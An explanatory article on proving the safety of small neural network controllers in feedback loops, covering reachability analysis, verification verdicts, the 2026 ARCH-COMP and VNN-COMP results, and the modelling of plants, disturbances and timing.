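# Proving that small neural network controllers are reliable in closed-loop control

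## What a neural network controller in a feedback loop is

A neural network controller is a neural network that steers a machine. Many times a second, it receives measurements of the machine's condition and returns a command for a motor, a fin or a brake. The command changes the machine's motion, which changes the next measurements the network receives. If the network is small and engineers know the equations that govern the machine, they can sometimes prove that the machine avoids unsafe states, or settles where it should, from every starting condition in a stated range. This is called verification. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls the network and machine together a "neural feedback system" and mentions "neural feedback loop" and "neural network control system" as other names for the same thing.

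### The plant, the state and the clock

An inverted pendulum has all the parts. A ball sits on the end of a light rod, and a motor at the pivot has to swing the rod towards upright and keep it from falling. Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a version of this plant that serves as a standard test case for verification tools. Its equation of motion is

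angular acceleration = (g/L) sin θ + (T − cω) / (mL²)

where θ is the angle from upright in radians, ω the angular velocity, T the motor's torque, m the mass of the ball, L the length of the rod, c the friction and g the strength of gravity. The test case sets m = L = 0.5, c = 0 and g = 1, which leaves 2 sin θ + 8T. The sine term is gravity tipping the ball over, and 8T is the motor's influence.

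The pair (θ, ω) is the state, which together with the torque T determines what the model pendulum does next. The angle alone is not enough, because a pendulum leaning at 1 radian (57 degrees) may be falling or rising. The torque is the command, and a controller is any function that turns the state into the command.

A computer applies that function at regular intervals. In the usual arrangement, described in *Computer Control* by Wittenmark, Åström and Årzén, a sampler measures the plant at regular instants, the computer calculates a command, and a hold circuit keeps that command constant until the next one arrives. This is called sample-and-hold, and the time between two runs of the controller is the control period, which is 0.05 time units for the test pendulum. The plant keeps moving during this period, so the command is based on an increasingly outdated measurement. For example, a pendulum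 that starts at rest at 1 radian with the motor off gains a velocity of about 0.084 before the controller runs again.

The length of the sampling period can determine whether the loop is stable. Wittenmark and colleagues simulate a disk drive arm under a controller that they designed for continuous time and then ran at fixed intervals. The arm moves almost as it would under the continuous version when the period is 0.3, but the loop becomes unstable when the period is 1.4. Whether a loop behaves well therefore depends on the plant and the sampling period as well as the controller.

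### The network

The controllers in question are mostly feedforward networks, in which numbers pass through a series of layers and never turn back. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, gives the standard definition. Each layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of biases b, which gives z = Wx + b. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, to every entry of z. Three activations are common:

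- ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones by zero;
- the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1;
- tanh, a similar curve between −1 and 1.

In the standard definition, the last layer applies no activation function, so its weighted sum is the command. The *Inverted Pendulum* page in the documentation for JuliaReach, a software suite for this kind of analysis, describes a pendulum controller with two inputs (angle and velocity), two hidden layers of 25 ReLU units each, and one output (torque). This network has 751 weights and biases. They are fixed after training, so the network is an ordinary function that always returns the same torque for the same state.

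Training can set those constants in more than one way. The pendulum network was trained by behaviour cloning, which means it learned to copy another controller from recorded examples. The copied controller is often a model predictive controller, a program that searches for the sequence of commands with the best total score over the next stretch of time, applies the start of it, and searches again at the next control period. Sasaki and colleagues include a car-like vehicle whose network imitates such a program, and a spacecraft-docking network trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to favour commands that earned more reward in trial runs. Both methods visit only finitely many states during training. The network also returns commands for all the other states, and ordinary training does not guarantee that these commands are sensible.

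### A loop small enough to work by hand

The smallest useful example has one number x as its state and two neurons in its controller. The plant is

next state = 1.2x + u

where u is the command. Left alone (u = 0), the state grows by 20% a step: from 1 it goes to 1.2, 1.44 and 1.728. The network is

u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Its hidden layer has the weights 1 and −1, its output layer has the weights −1 and 1, and all biases are zero. For positive x the second ReLU is zero and u = −x. For negative x the first ReLU is zero and the second returns −x, so again u = −x. Plant and network together, the closed loop, therefore obey next state = 1.2x − x = 0.2x. Three steps from x = 1 look like this:

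| Step | State x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Command u | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.04 | 0.008 |

The table follows one starting state, but the formula 0.2x covers every starting state between −1 and 1. After one step the state lies between −0.2 and 0.2, after two steps between −0.04 and 0.04, and so on. This is a complete proof that the closed loop drives all of these states toward zero. With 50 hidden neurons and a sine in the plant, the algebra no longer simplifies this way, and software has to compute guaranteed bounds instead.

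### Open-loop and closed-loop properties

Much research on neural network verification concerns the network by itself. An open-loop property is a statement about a single run from input to output, such as "for every x between 0.1 and 1, the command is negative". The two-neuron network has this property, which sounds reassuring because a negative command pushes a positive state back towards zero.

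Tripling the output weights gives u = −3x. The property still holds, but the next state is now 1.2x − 3x = −1.8x. Starting from 1, the state goes to −1.8, 3.24 and −5.83. The controller pushes in the right direction at every step, but too hard, so each swing is larger than the last.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, make the same point about a set of networks that issue turn advisories to unmanned aircraft. One well-studied open-loop property is that the networks command a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing. Proving this property does not prove that the aircraft miss each other, because that depends on how the unmanned aircraft responds to the command and on the advisories the networks issue over the next few seconds.

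Tool builders hold separate competitions for open-loop problems (VNN-COMP) and closed-loop problems (the ARCH-COMP category that Sasaki and colleagues report on). In 2026, the ARCH-COMP category had four tools and 12 test cases.

### Why testing leaves gaps

An alternative to proof is to simulate the loop from many starting states and look for violations of the specification. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) classes this as falsification, because it searches a finite number of scenarios for violations. It takes little computation, and any violation it finds is real to the extent that the model and simulator are accurate. But finding no violations doesn't prove that the controller is reliable, because a region of states always contains infinitely many that were not simulated.

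Bak and Tran measured how large the gap can be. They already knew that the collision-avoidance loop was unsafe, because their own method, which works backwards from collisions, usually found a failing encounter in under a minute. They then ran random simulations in batches of 1.5 million, with a hundred batches for each type of encounter. When the two aircraft started at different altitudes and the vertical gap was closing, a batch contained 0.07 collisions on average, or about seven in 150 million runs, so at least nine in ten batches had no collisions. The few collisions they found were also misleading, because the protected aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second in any of them, while the backward search found a collision at 964.

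A proof covers a whole set of starting states. *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Chen and Sankaranarayanan, describes reachability analysis, the computation of all states a system can get into, as important because it can explore a model's behaviour exhaustively. The result applies only to the model and the set of starting states that someone specified.

### Kinds of requirement

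Most closed-loop requirements are one of four kinds, or a combination of them. The two-neuron loop satisfies every example in the middle column when it starts anywhere between −1 and 1.

| Requirement | Two-neuron loop | Test case in Sasaki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a set | x never exceeds 1.5 | A car keeps a safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead brakes |
| Reach a set by a deadline | x gets between −0.01 and 0.01 within three steps | A vehicle arrives in a small box around its target within 10 s |
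| Remain in a set | x stays between −1 and 1 | A cart on a spring stays within fixed limits for 20 s |
| Settle at a point | x tends to 0 | A pole on a cart comes to rest upright, mid-rail |

Remaining in a set is the same as avoiding everything outside it. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines avoidance as a condition on every step: no state that the loop can possibly be in may be unsafe. Reaching a goal set requires only that each starting state have some step, no later than the deadline, at which the loop is inside the set whatever the disturbances (unknown but bounded influences such as wind). That step can differ between starting states. In the two-neuron loop, x = 1 needs three steps to get within 0.01 of zero and x = 0.04 needs one.

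Settling concerns all future time, so no simulation or computation of finite length can prove it alone. The proof usually uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases along every trajectory. The cart-and-pole test case instead requires only that position, angle and angular velocity all stay within 0.001 of zero from second 8 to second 10.

### Verified, falsified, unknown

A verification tool returns one of three verdicts. "Verified" means it has proved that the loop meets the requirement from every starting state in the set. "Falsified" means it has found a counterexample, a starting state from which the loop breaks the requirement. "Unknown" means it has found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

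The pendulum provides an example of each definite verdict. Its angle is required to stay between 0 and 1 radian from time 0.5 to time 1. JuliaReach proves this in about eight seconds for starting angles from 1 to 1.175 and starting velocities from 0 to 0.2. The requirement fails if the range of starting angles is extended to 1.2, because a pendulum that starts at an angle of 1.2 with a velocity of 0.2 is still beyond 1 radian at time 0.5. Computing this single counterexample takes a third of a second.

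A method is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. A tool that always answers "unknown" is sound, so soundness alone doesn't make a tool useful, but without it a "verified" result can't be trusted. Sound tools usually rely on over-approximation. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes the common procedure, in which the tool propagates forward in time a set that is certain to contain every reachable state, and checks whether it overlaps the unsafe set. If there is no overlap, no reachable state is unsafe. If there is overlap, the check doesn't show whether the loop can actually reach an unsafe state or the overlap comes only from the over-approximation. For the two-neuron loop, a crude tool that bounds 1.2x and u separately finds only that the next state lies between −2.2 and 2.2, which is correct but too loose to show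 that x stays between −1 and 1.

An "unknown" verdict therefore does not mean that the controller violates its specification. CORA, a reachability tool from Munich, returned 14 verified, seven falsified and two unknown verdicts in the 2026 competition. One unknown was the docking spacecraft, whose simulated runs looked stable even though the computed reachable set grew uncontrollably. Better tools will return fewer unknowns but cannot eliminate them. Chen and Sankaranarayanan point out that either continuous states or switching between modes can make the general problem undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer every case.

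A counterexample is easier for an outsider to check than a "verified" verdict, because anyone can replay it, while "verified" depends on the tool being correct. The VNN-COMP rules reflect this difference. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply the offending input, and the organisers run the network on it (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A correct verdict earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong verdict loses 150 points.

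Even a correct "verified" result applies only to the starting set used in the proof. CORA's 14 verified results include the cart and pole, but only for a starting range cut to 40% of its original width in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

### The order of work

To prove that a controller is reliable, an engineer first judges whether the network is small enough, and the plant well enough understood, to make a proof worth attempting. The engineer then writes down the equations, the control period, the disturbances, the starting set and the requirement. The next step is to compute bounds on the network's output over whole regions of states, and use them either to follow the loop forward for a limited time or to prove a property that holds for all time. Alternatively, the engineer can prove a general rule about which commands are safe in which state,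 then check the network against it. If the result is "falsified" or "unknown", the engineer changes the network, the method or the claim. A successful proof applies to a mathematical function and an idealised plant, so the engineer still has to consider the real machine, which runs compiled code with rounding errors and whose mass and friction are not known exactly.

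## Why small controllers are a good target for proof

### The parts of a good case

Adaptive cruise control has everything that makes a proof feasible. The controller holds a car at a set speed, but slows it down when the car in front gets too close. In the version that Sasaki and colleagues use as a test case, a network with five layers of 20 neurons reads five numbers (set speed, desired time gap, own speed, distance and relative speed) and returns an acceleration. Six short equations describe how the two cars move. The car in front brakes, and for the next five seconds the loop has to satisfy

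distance ≥ 10 + 1.4 × own speed

At the start, the distance is at least 79 and the right-hand side is at most 52.28. The proof has to show that the controller never lets the distance fall below the right-hand side.

The controller has five inputs, few enough for a tool to cover every combination in a given range, and its hundred neurons take little compute to bound. Engineers know the equations of motion, so the tool can calculate what a command does to the cars. The requirement is an inequality on the state, so a computer can test it for a whole set of states at once. A collision is also serious enough to justify the work of modelling and proving.

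No formula defines which arrangements of pixels show a stop sign, so researchers can't prove that an image classifier, a network that assigns a label to a picture, recognizes every stop sign. They instead prove local robustness, which means that the network's answer for one picture with a known label stays the same when every pixel changes by at most a small amount, often 1/255 of the brightness range. Fink, Adiego and colleagues point out in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that most verification algorithms handle only this local kind of question. A proof about a controller can cover every state in a region, rather than only small changes to one example.

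A controller that steers by camera has the same problem as the classifier. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one way around it, for a network that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Researchers placed a second network in front of the controller to generate a camera image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, so tools can check it. The result covers only the images that the second network can generate, and a real camera may produce others.

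### Why exact answers are expensive

Each of the pendulum controller's 50 ReLU neurons can be "on" (its input passes through) or "off" (it returns zero), so there are up to 2^50 combinations, about a quadrillion. Within any one combination the network is a linear function and easy to check, so the difficulty comes from the number of combinations.

Nobody knows a method that avoids this growth in every case. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for all of them would also solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Logic puzzles show the connection. Let a, b and c each be 0 (false) or 1 (true). The condition "a or b or not c" fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. The neuron

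ReLU(c − a − b)

returns 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. A network with one such neuron per condition, whose output is 1 minus their sum, reaches 1 exactly when all the conditions hold. Two more neurons per variable exclude values between 0 and 1, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. Asking whether this network can output 1 is then the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution.

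VNN-COMP includes 100 networks of this kind, with up to 100 variables each. Four of the 13 tools in the 2026 results of Ladner and colleagues solved all of them, so an engineer may learn little about a particular network from a worst-case theorem. Controllers also have an advantage over puzzles, because many neurons stay on one side of zero across a small region of states. In the two-neuron loop, for example, knowing that x is positive fixes both neurons.

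Most tools compute bounds instead of exact answers. When the bounds are too loose, the tools cut the region into smaller boxes and bound each one separately, which is called splitting. Splitting adds a second kind of exponential growth, in the number of state dimensions, because cutting each of n dimensions into 10 parts produces 10^n boxes. The last column assumes each box takes a millisecond.

| State dimensions | Boxes | Computing time |
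|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.1 seconds |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10 seconds |
| 6 | 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 32 years |

In practice, engineers split only the dimensions where it helps. For a quadrotor drone with 12 state variables, an analysis using CROWN-Reach, a tool from the University of Illinois, split three dimensions into eight parts each and a fourth into two, and left the rest whole, for a total of 1,024 boxes.

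### Dimensions and steps count for more than neurons

Two test cases from Sasaki and colleagues, the quadrotor and a simplified car called the unicycle, suggest how much the dimension matters. In both, the network runs 50 times before the deadline.

| | Unicycle | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | 500 | 192 |
| State variables | 4 | 12 |
| Time for CROWN-Reach | 10.5 s | 3,466 s |
| Time for CORA | 8.0 s | 33.4 s |

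The quadrotor's controller has fewer than half as many neurons as the car's, but CROWN-Reach took 330 times as long on the quadrotor. Network size isn't the only difference between the two cases. The quadrotor's equations are more complicated, and its starting ranges are 0.8 wide in six dimensions, while the car's are at most 0.05 wide. The choice of method also matters, since CORA's times for the two cases differ much less. JuliaReach could not prove the quadrotor case until its developers shrank each of the six ranges to a hundredth of its width, which reduced the starting volume to a trillionth of the original.

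The number of control steps matters because errors accumulate. At each step, a tool slightly over-approximates the set of states the system can reach, and the next step starts from that enlarged set. If each step adds 1% to the set's width and nothing in the loop shrinks the excess, the set is 64% too wide after 50 steps and about 145 times its correct width after 500. The cart-and-pole controller runs every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 steps. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency is why most tools failed on it.

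The two-neuron loop shows that computed bounds can become far too wide even with almost no neurons. The crude tool that bounds 1.2x and u separately multiplies the width of its set by 2.2 at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, the tool's bounds after ten steps are about −2,656 and 2,656, although the true value is within 0.0000002 of zero.

The number of neurons still affects how much computation a proof takes, but it predicts difficulty poorly. VNN-COMP has a set of stability questions about a drone controller whose whole network has 275 parameters (weights and biases). Only two tools answered all of these questions in 2026, and no other tool answered more than 11%. But seven tools answered every question about a set of aircraft maintenance networks with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters. The values of the weights can also matter more than size. Sasaki and colleagues include two robot controllers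 with the same layers and the same task, one of which was trained for robustness. CORA verified the robust one in 2.3 seconds and the ordinary one in 412 seconds.

### What the tools could handle in 2026

Two yearly competitions show the state of the art. One is ARCH-COMP, which is part of a workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems. Its category for neural network controllers ran for the eighth time in 2026. Researchers propose cases, each with a plant, a trained network, a set of starting states and a requirement, and tool developers try to prove that the requirement holds or show that it fails. All tools run on the same hardware, but the organisers don't rank the participants.

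The networks in ARCH-COMP 2026 had at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers, 12 inputs and six outputs. The organisers chose the 12 cases, which were the same as in 2025, so these maximums do not show the largest networks the tools can handle. The network with 12 inputs and six outputs controls a model airplane, and three tools found counterexamples showing that it violates its requirement. The largest plant for which a tool proved the requirement was the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables.

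The VNN-COMP competition has tested tools on networks in isolation every year since 2020. Teams submit their software, and the organisers run it on cloud computers that cost the same for every team. The networks in the 2025 edition ranged from logic-puzzle networks with about 100 parameters to an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. The tools can't settle every question about the large networks. The 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 129 of 200 questions about image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters that year, and 160 of 200 in 2026.

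The networks in the two competitions therefore differ in size by a factor of thousands, mainly because a controller proof has to cover more. It must account for dozens or hundreds of runs of the network, with a nonlinear plant between them and a starting set that may be wide in every dimension, whereas an image proof covers one run on small changes to one picture.

### Where engineers use or try small networks

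The ARCH-COMP cases give an idea of the sizes that researchers consider realistic.

| Task | Inputs or state variables | Hidden layers | Control period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping distance to the car ahead | 5 | 5 × 20 neurons | 0.1 s |
| Vertical aircraft collision avoidance | 3, in nine networks | 5 × 20 neurons each | 1 s |
| Turning a rigid body such as a spacecraft | 6 | 3 × 64 neurons | 0.1 s |
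| Flying a quadrotor to a set height | 12 | 3 × 64 neurons | 0.1 s |
| Docking one spacecraft with another | 4 | 2 × 256 neurons | 1 s |

These are all test cases, and being in a competition does not show that anyone uses them to fly or drive. Projects at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, are closer to practical use. Fink and colleagues list some that use networks to regulate cooling towers, steer particle beams and align crystal collimators, which clean up the beam of the Large Hadron Collider. Researchers have already verified some properties of the cooling tower network, such as whether the fans can reach a given range of speeds.

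Engineers trained the small ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks to replace a large table of precomputed scores. According to Kaulen and colleagues, there are 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, for a total of about 600,000 parameters.

Other networks replace a slow controller. A model predictive controller's search may take longer in some states than in others, while a network that imitates it always does the same amount of arithmetic. The pendulum network, for example, needs 700 multiplications per command, which a cheap processor can finish on time. CERN's cooling tower network also imitates a model predictive controller.

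### Why not keep a classical controller?

If a task is simple enough to verify, it may also be simple enough for a controller without a neural network. Engineers have long-established ways to prove the stability of linear control laws, which multiply the state by fixed numbers. The two-neuron network is an extreme case, since it computes u = −x, which takes one line of code. The network that turns a rigid body in Sasaki and colleagues' paper learned to copy a known classical nonlinear controller. The network is useful for testing verification tools, but an engineer who already has the original controller would need another reason to install the copy.

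Fink and colleagues note that model-based controllers satisfy their safety and stability constraints by construction, whereas neural networks can respond unpredictably to small changes in their inputs. Someone who trains a network to copy a model predictive controller loses that guarantee and has to verify the network to get it back. The process industry has a further obstacle because its functional safety standard, IEC 61511, does not address neural networks in safety systems.

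Engineers may lose simple protections when they move from traditional to AI-enabled controllers. In *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026) compared 31 controllers of each kind built in Simulink, a widely used design program. Traditional designs often contain blocks that enforce limits, such as one that caps the current sent to a motor. These blocks were largely absent from the AI-enabled designs, although the practitioners surveyed expected to find them. The sample includes example models and competition benchmarks, so commercial products may differ.

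This particular loss is easy to avoid. Two extra ReLU neurons hold a command u between −1 and 1, because

ReLU(u + 1) − ReLU(u − 1) − 1

equals u inside that range and stays at the nearer limit outside it. A verification tool can treat the cap as part of the network.

A network therefore makes most sense where a good controller exists but is too large or too slow for the machine. Fink and colleagues give another common argument for networks, which is that they can learn from data without an explicit model of the plant. That may be a good reason to use a network, but a closed-loop proof still needs equations for the plant, or at least bounds on its behaviour, to combine with the network.

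### Do the results carry over to large AI systems?

Some researchers hope to give powerful AI systems guarantees of the same kind. The best-funded attempt in Britain is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple (2024) makes the case for it in *Safeguarded AI*. Developers mostly test an advanced model by asking it a finite set of questions or by letting skilled users try to provoke unsafe answers. As with simulated runs of a controller, finding no problem is weak evidence about the situations that nobody tried. Dalrymple would prefer a bound on the probability of harm that holds for an infinite family of starting conditions.

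Under the plan, large general-purpose AI models would help experts write a mathematical model of a system such as an electricity grid, along with a safety requirement, and people would audit both. Developers would then train a task-specific network that is easy to verify. AI systems would search for a proof that this network meets the requirement, and a separate, formally verified program would check the proof. The plan does not involve direct proofs about the general-purpose models. Controlling the grid is a closed-loop problem in which the grid is the plant and the task-specific network is the controller. Dalrymple also distinguishes open-loop from closed-loop properties, noting that a requirement on inputs and outputs alone can express robustness but not physical safety.

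The guarantees may be weaker than those for a small controller. The original thesis required sound bounds, but the revised version also allows estimates that become correct only in the limit, provided that training includes a search for failures.

Dalrymple acknowledges that many people consider the whole standard impossible or impracticable, and gives three of their objections. The first is that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. The second is that, even with a specification, training a system that provably meets it would not be economically competitive. The third is that the economy would adopt mainstream AI anyway.

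Work on small controllers answers the objection about specification for some tasks. A safe distance between two cars can be written as an inequality, and so can many limits in a power grid. VNN-COMP includes networks with up to 680,000 parameters that predict how to run a grid. Verifiers check whether the predictions respect limits on voltage, generation and the load on each line. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 68 of these 69 questions. Each question concerns a single open-loop prediction, so the results do not show that a grid stays safe over time.

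Language systems are much harder to verify than small controllers. A VNN-COMP test set on chatbot safety uses a network with 128 hidden neurons that sorts sentences into two classes, for example whether or not a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A large language model first turns each sentence into numbers, 30 of which go into the small network. Verification tools prove that the small network gives the right class for every point in a box of such numbers. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and some rewordings of a sentence may fall outside the box.

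Physical environments can be hard to specify as well. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of about 30 specialists, describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. It lists difficulties such as modelling an unpredictable environment and dealing with components whose inner workings cannot be inspected, and a proof about a pendulum does not help with either.

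Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built a verification tool called Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding agent. It came second of 13 in VNN-COMP 2026 and gave no wrong verdicts in the main track. If AI systems can also write good models and find proofs, verification may become practical for plants that now take too much work to model. The number of boxes would still grow exponentially, and people would still have to judge whether the model is right.

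ARIA's programme now puts more emphasis on AI that verifies other systems than on training AI that others can verify. Its 2024 thesis had three areas: tools, machine learning and applications. The current *Funded projects* page lists only tools and applications, although the theory projects still cover neural network controllers and proofs about them. The page describes the goal as using fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical digital and physical systems, and funding is open for work on cybersecurity.

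Success with small controllers therefore supports a limited claim about larger AI. If a large system uses a small network for a well-modelled task, a proof of reliability can cover that network, but it does not extend to the large system's other behaviour.

### Which cases to prove

The sizes below are rules of thumb based on the 2026 competitions, and better tools will raise them.

- Prove the network if engineers can write down the plant's equations and bound their errors, the state has at most about a dozen variables, the requirement is an inequality on the state, and a failure would cost more than the proof. If the controller runs hundreds of times before the deadline, a proof that covers all future time may be easier than following the loop step by step.
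- Wrap the network in a simpler safeguard if it is too large to verify or reads camera images, but a few reliable measurements are enough to recognise danger and a safe fallback exists, such as braking. The proof then concerns the safeguard, the fallback and the plant, and the network can be of any size.
- Do without the network if a classical controller meets the requirement on the available hardware. The same applies if a failure would be serious and nobody can supply either a model of the plant or a safe fallback.

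## Writing down the plant, the timing and the requirement

A tool proves a statement about a model, which an engineer has to write. Farrell and colleagues describe such statements as usually having an assumption and a guarantee, so that if some properties hold beforehand, others hold afterwards. For a closed loop, the assumptions are the equations, the starting set, the disturbances and the timing, and the guarantee is the requirement.

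If the model leaves out behaviour that the machine shows, the theorem can be true and the machine can still fail. Allowing behaviour that never occurs, such as stronger wind than ever blows, makes the proof harder, but it still covers the machine. An engineer who is unsure should therefore allow more behaviour and accept that the proof may fail.

### State variables and equations

The state has to include everything that affects what happens next. In the cruise-control test case, the network commands an acceleration, but the car takes a moment to respond:

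rate of change of acceleration = −2 × acceleration + 2 × command − 0.0001 × speed²

The last term is air drag. After a sudden command to brake, the car reaches 63% of the commanded deceleration in half a second. A simpler model could drop acceleration from the state and assume the car reaches the commanded deceleration instantly. Over five seconds of braking at 2 m/s², the car travels about 4.5 metres further in the fuller model than in the simpler one, so a proof based on the simpler model would overestimate the remaining gap by that much.

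Researchers sometimes leave out a variable on purpose. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, present VerticalCAS, a research model of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Once a second, one of nine small networks advises the pilot whether to climb or descend. The state consists of the other aircraft's relative altitude, the pilot's own climb rate, the number of seconds until the two paths cross, and the previous advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer assume that the other aircraft flies level, so they leave out its climb rate. This reduces the state by one dimension, but the proof doesn't cover cases where the other aircraft climbs.

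Copying errors are also common. VerticalCAS gives advisories such as "climb at least 1,500 feet per minute". The competition report by Sasaki and colleagues gives these rates in feet per second, which would mean climbing faster than sound. Its equation for the countdown also adds a second at each step instead of subtracting one. The countdown decreases in CORA's plots, so its developers evidently used the intended equation, but anyone who built a model from the printed text would prove something about a different encounter.

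Some tools need a plant that moves in steps. The competition converts its continuous equations with the forward Euler method, which finds the next state by adding the rate of change times the step length to the current state. This treats the rate as constant during each step, which is only approximately true. If the state of the plant in the two-neuron loop grows continuously by 20% per step without control, its growth rate is 0.182 per step, and the Euler version grows by only 18.2%. After ten steps, the true state is 6.2 times its starting value, but the Euler state is only 5.3 times. This error is dangerous because the model's state grows more slowly than the plant's.

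For a cart on a frictionless spring, the error goes the other way. The competition cart's controller runs once a second. An Euler model of the cart and spring with one-second steps multiplies the size of the swing by √2 at every step, or by 1,024 in 20 seconds, while a real frictionless cart would keep swinging by the same amount. An engineer can avoid both problems by adding a bound on the Euler error to the model, or by using a tool that encloses the continuous motion. Either way, checking whether the equations fit the actual machine requires measurements.

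### The starting set

The spacecraft-docking case shows how much depends on where the loop starts. The craft has to obey a speed limit that tightens as it approaches its target:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

Each of its two coordinates starts between 70 and 106, and each component of its velocity between −0.28 and 0.28. At the nearest starting point, 99 from the origin, the speed limit is 0.403. The fastest starting speed is 0.396, just below that limit. With a velocity range of ±0.29, some starting states would break the limit at time zero, and the verdict would be "falsified" whatever the network did.

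JuliaReach proved this requirement only for starting velocities within ±0.14. The highest starting speed in this range is 0.198, less than half the limit at the nearest point. The reduced set is half as wide as the original in two dimensions, and it excludes all the states in which the craft starts close to violating the requirement.

### Disturbances and sensor error

Suppose an unknown push w, never larger than d, acts on the two-neuron loop at every step. The next state is then 0.2x + w, so

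|next state| ≤ 0.2|x| + d

With d = 0.1 and a start at 1, the bound falls to 0.3, 0.16 and 0.132, tending towards 0.125. For any d, it tends to 1.25d, the solution of r = 0.2r + d. A steady push of size d drives the state to this value, so no better bound exists. The claim "x tends to 0" is therefore false for any d above zero, and the loop settles only to within 1.25d of its target.

Other requirements allow a larger d. The state stays between −1 and 1 as long as d is at most 0.8, because 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. Guaranteeing that a state starting at 1 gets within 0.01 of zero requires d to be below 0.008, one hundredth of the first limit.

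The model also has to specify how the disturbance may vary over time. In the unicycle case, an error of at most 0.0001 acts on the car's acceleration, and JuliaReach models it as an unknown constant. A constant can represent a steady bias but not a gust that changes direction. If the two-neuron controller is changed to u = −1.4x, for example, the loop becomes next state = −0.2x + w and overshoots slightly. A constant push of d then moves the state by only 0.83d in the long run, but a push that switches sign at every step moves it by 1.25d, so a bound proved for constant pushes would be wrong for alternating ones. This hardly matters in the unicycle case, because the error can change the car's speed by only 0.001 in ten seconds, but for the same reason a proof "with disturbances" adds little there.

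Random simulation is a poor guide to what disturbances can do. Julian and Kochenderfer also studied a car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill and must rock back and forth to gain momentum. The network commands −1, 0 or 1, and a disturbance adds to the command. In 10,000 simulations with random disturbances, the time to reach the top was the same at every disturbance level because the pushes averaged out. When the disturbance always opposed the car, it reached the top in simulation only for disturbances below 0.5. The proof succeeded up to 0.25, and the difference between these limits is at least partly due to over-approximation.

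Sensor error enters through the controller. If the two-neuron network reads x + e instead of x, it returns −x − e, and the next state is 0.2x − e. A sensor error of at most d therefore has the same effect here as a push of at most d. A steeper controller would make the effect larger, because the network multiplies the error by its slope. Sensor error can also make an advisory system switch back and forth between opposite commands, which is one reason a proof for a horizontal collision-avoidance system failed with a 5% position error. None of the 12 competition cases includes sensor error, and only the unicycle's equations include a disturbance.

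### Control period and delay

In the 2026 competition, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that a pendulum's angle stays within the required range, but immrax, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, found a violation of the same requirement. A pendulum that starts at the largest angle and velocity in the set of starting states is still beyond the 1-radian limit when the requirement takes effect at time 0.5.

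Neither side made a mistake, because the tools analysed different timing. The first three analysed sample-and-hold, while immrax supports only continuous feedback, in which the network recomputes the torque at every instant. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) attributes the same disagreement in the previous year to this difference. The pendulum has so little margin that a small change in timing is enough to change the verdict. Under sample-and-hold, it fails once the starting angles extend from 1.175 to 1.2. The sample-and-hold result is the relevant one for a computer that updates the torque every 0.05 time units.

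The model must also specify when the requirement applies. A discrete model checks it only at the sampling instants, and a car at 30 metres per second travels three metres between checks 0.1 seconds apart. If the requirement must hold at every moment, the proof has to cover the motion between checks.

Sample-and-hold still assumes that the command takes effect at the instant of the measurement. In practice, the computer needs time to read the sensors and run the network. Suppose this takes a full step in the two-neuron loop, so that each command uses the previous state:

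x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − x(k−1)

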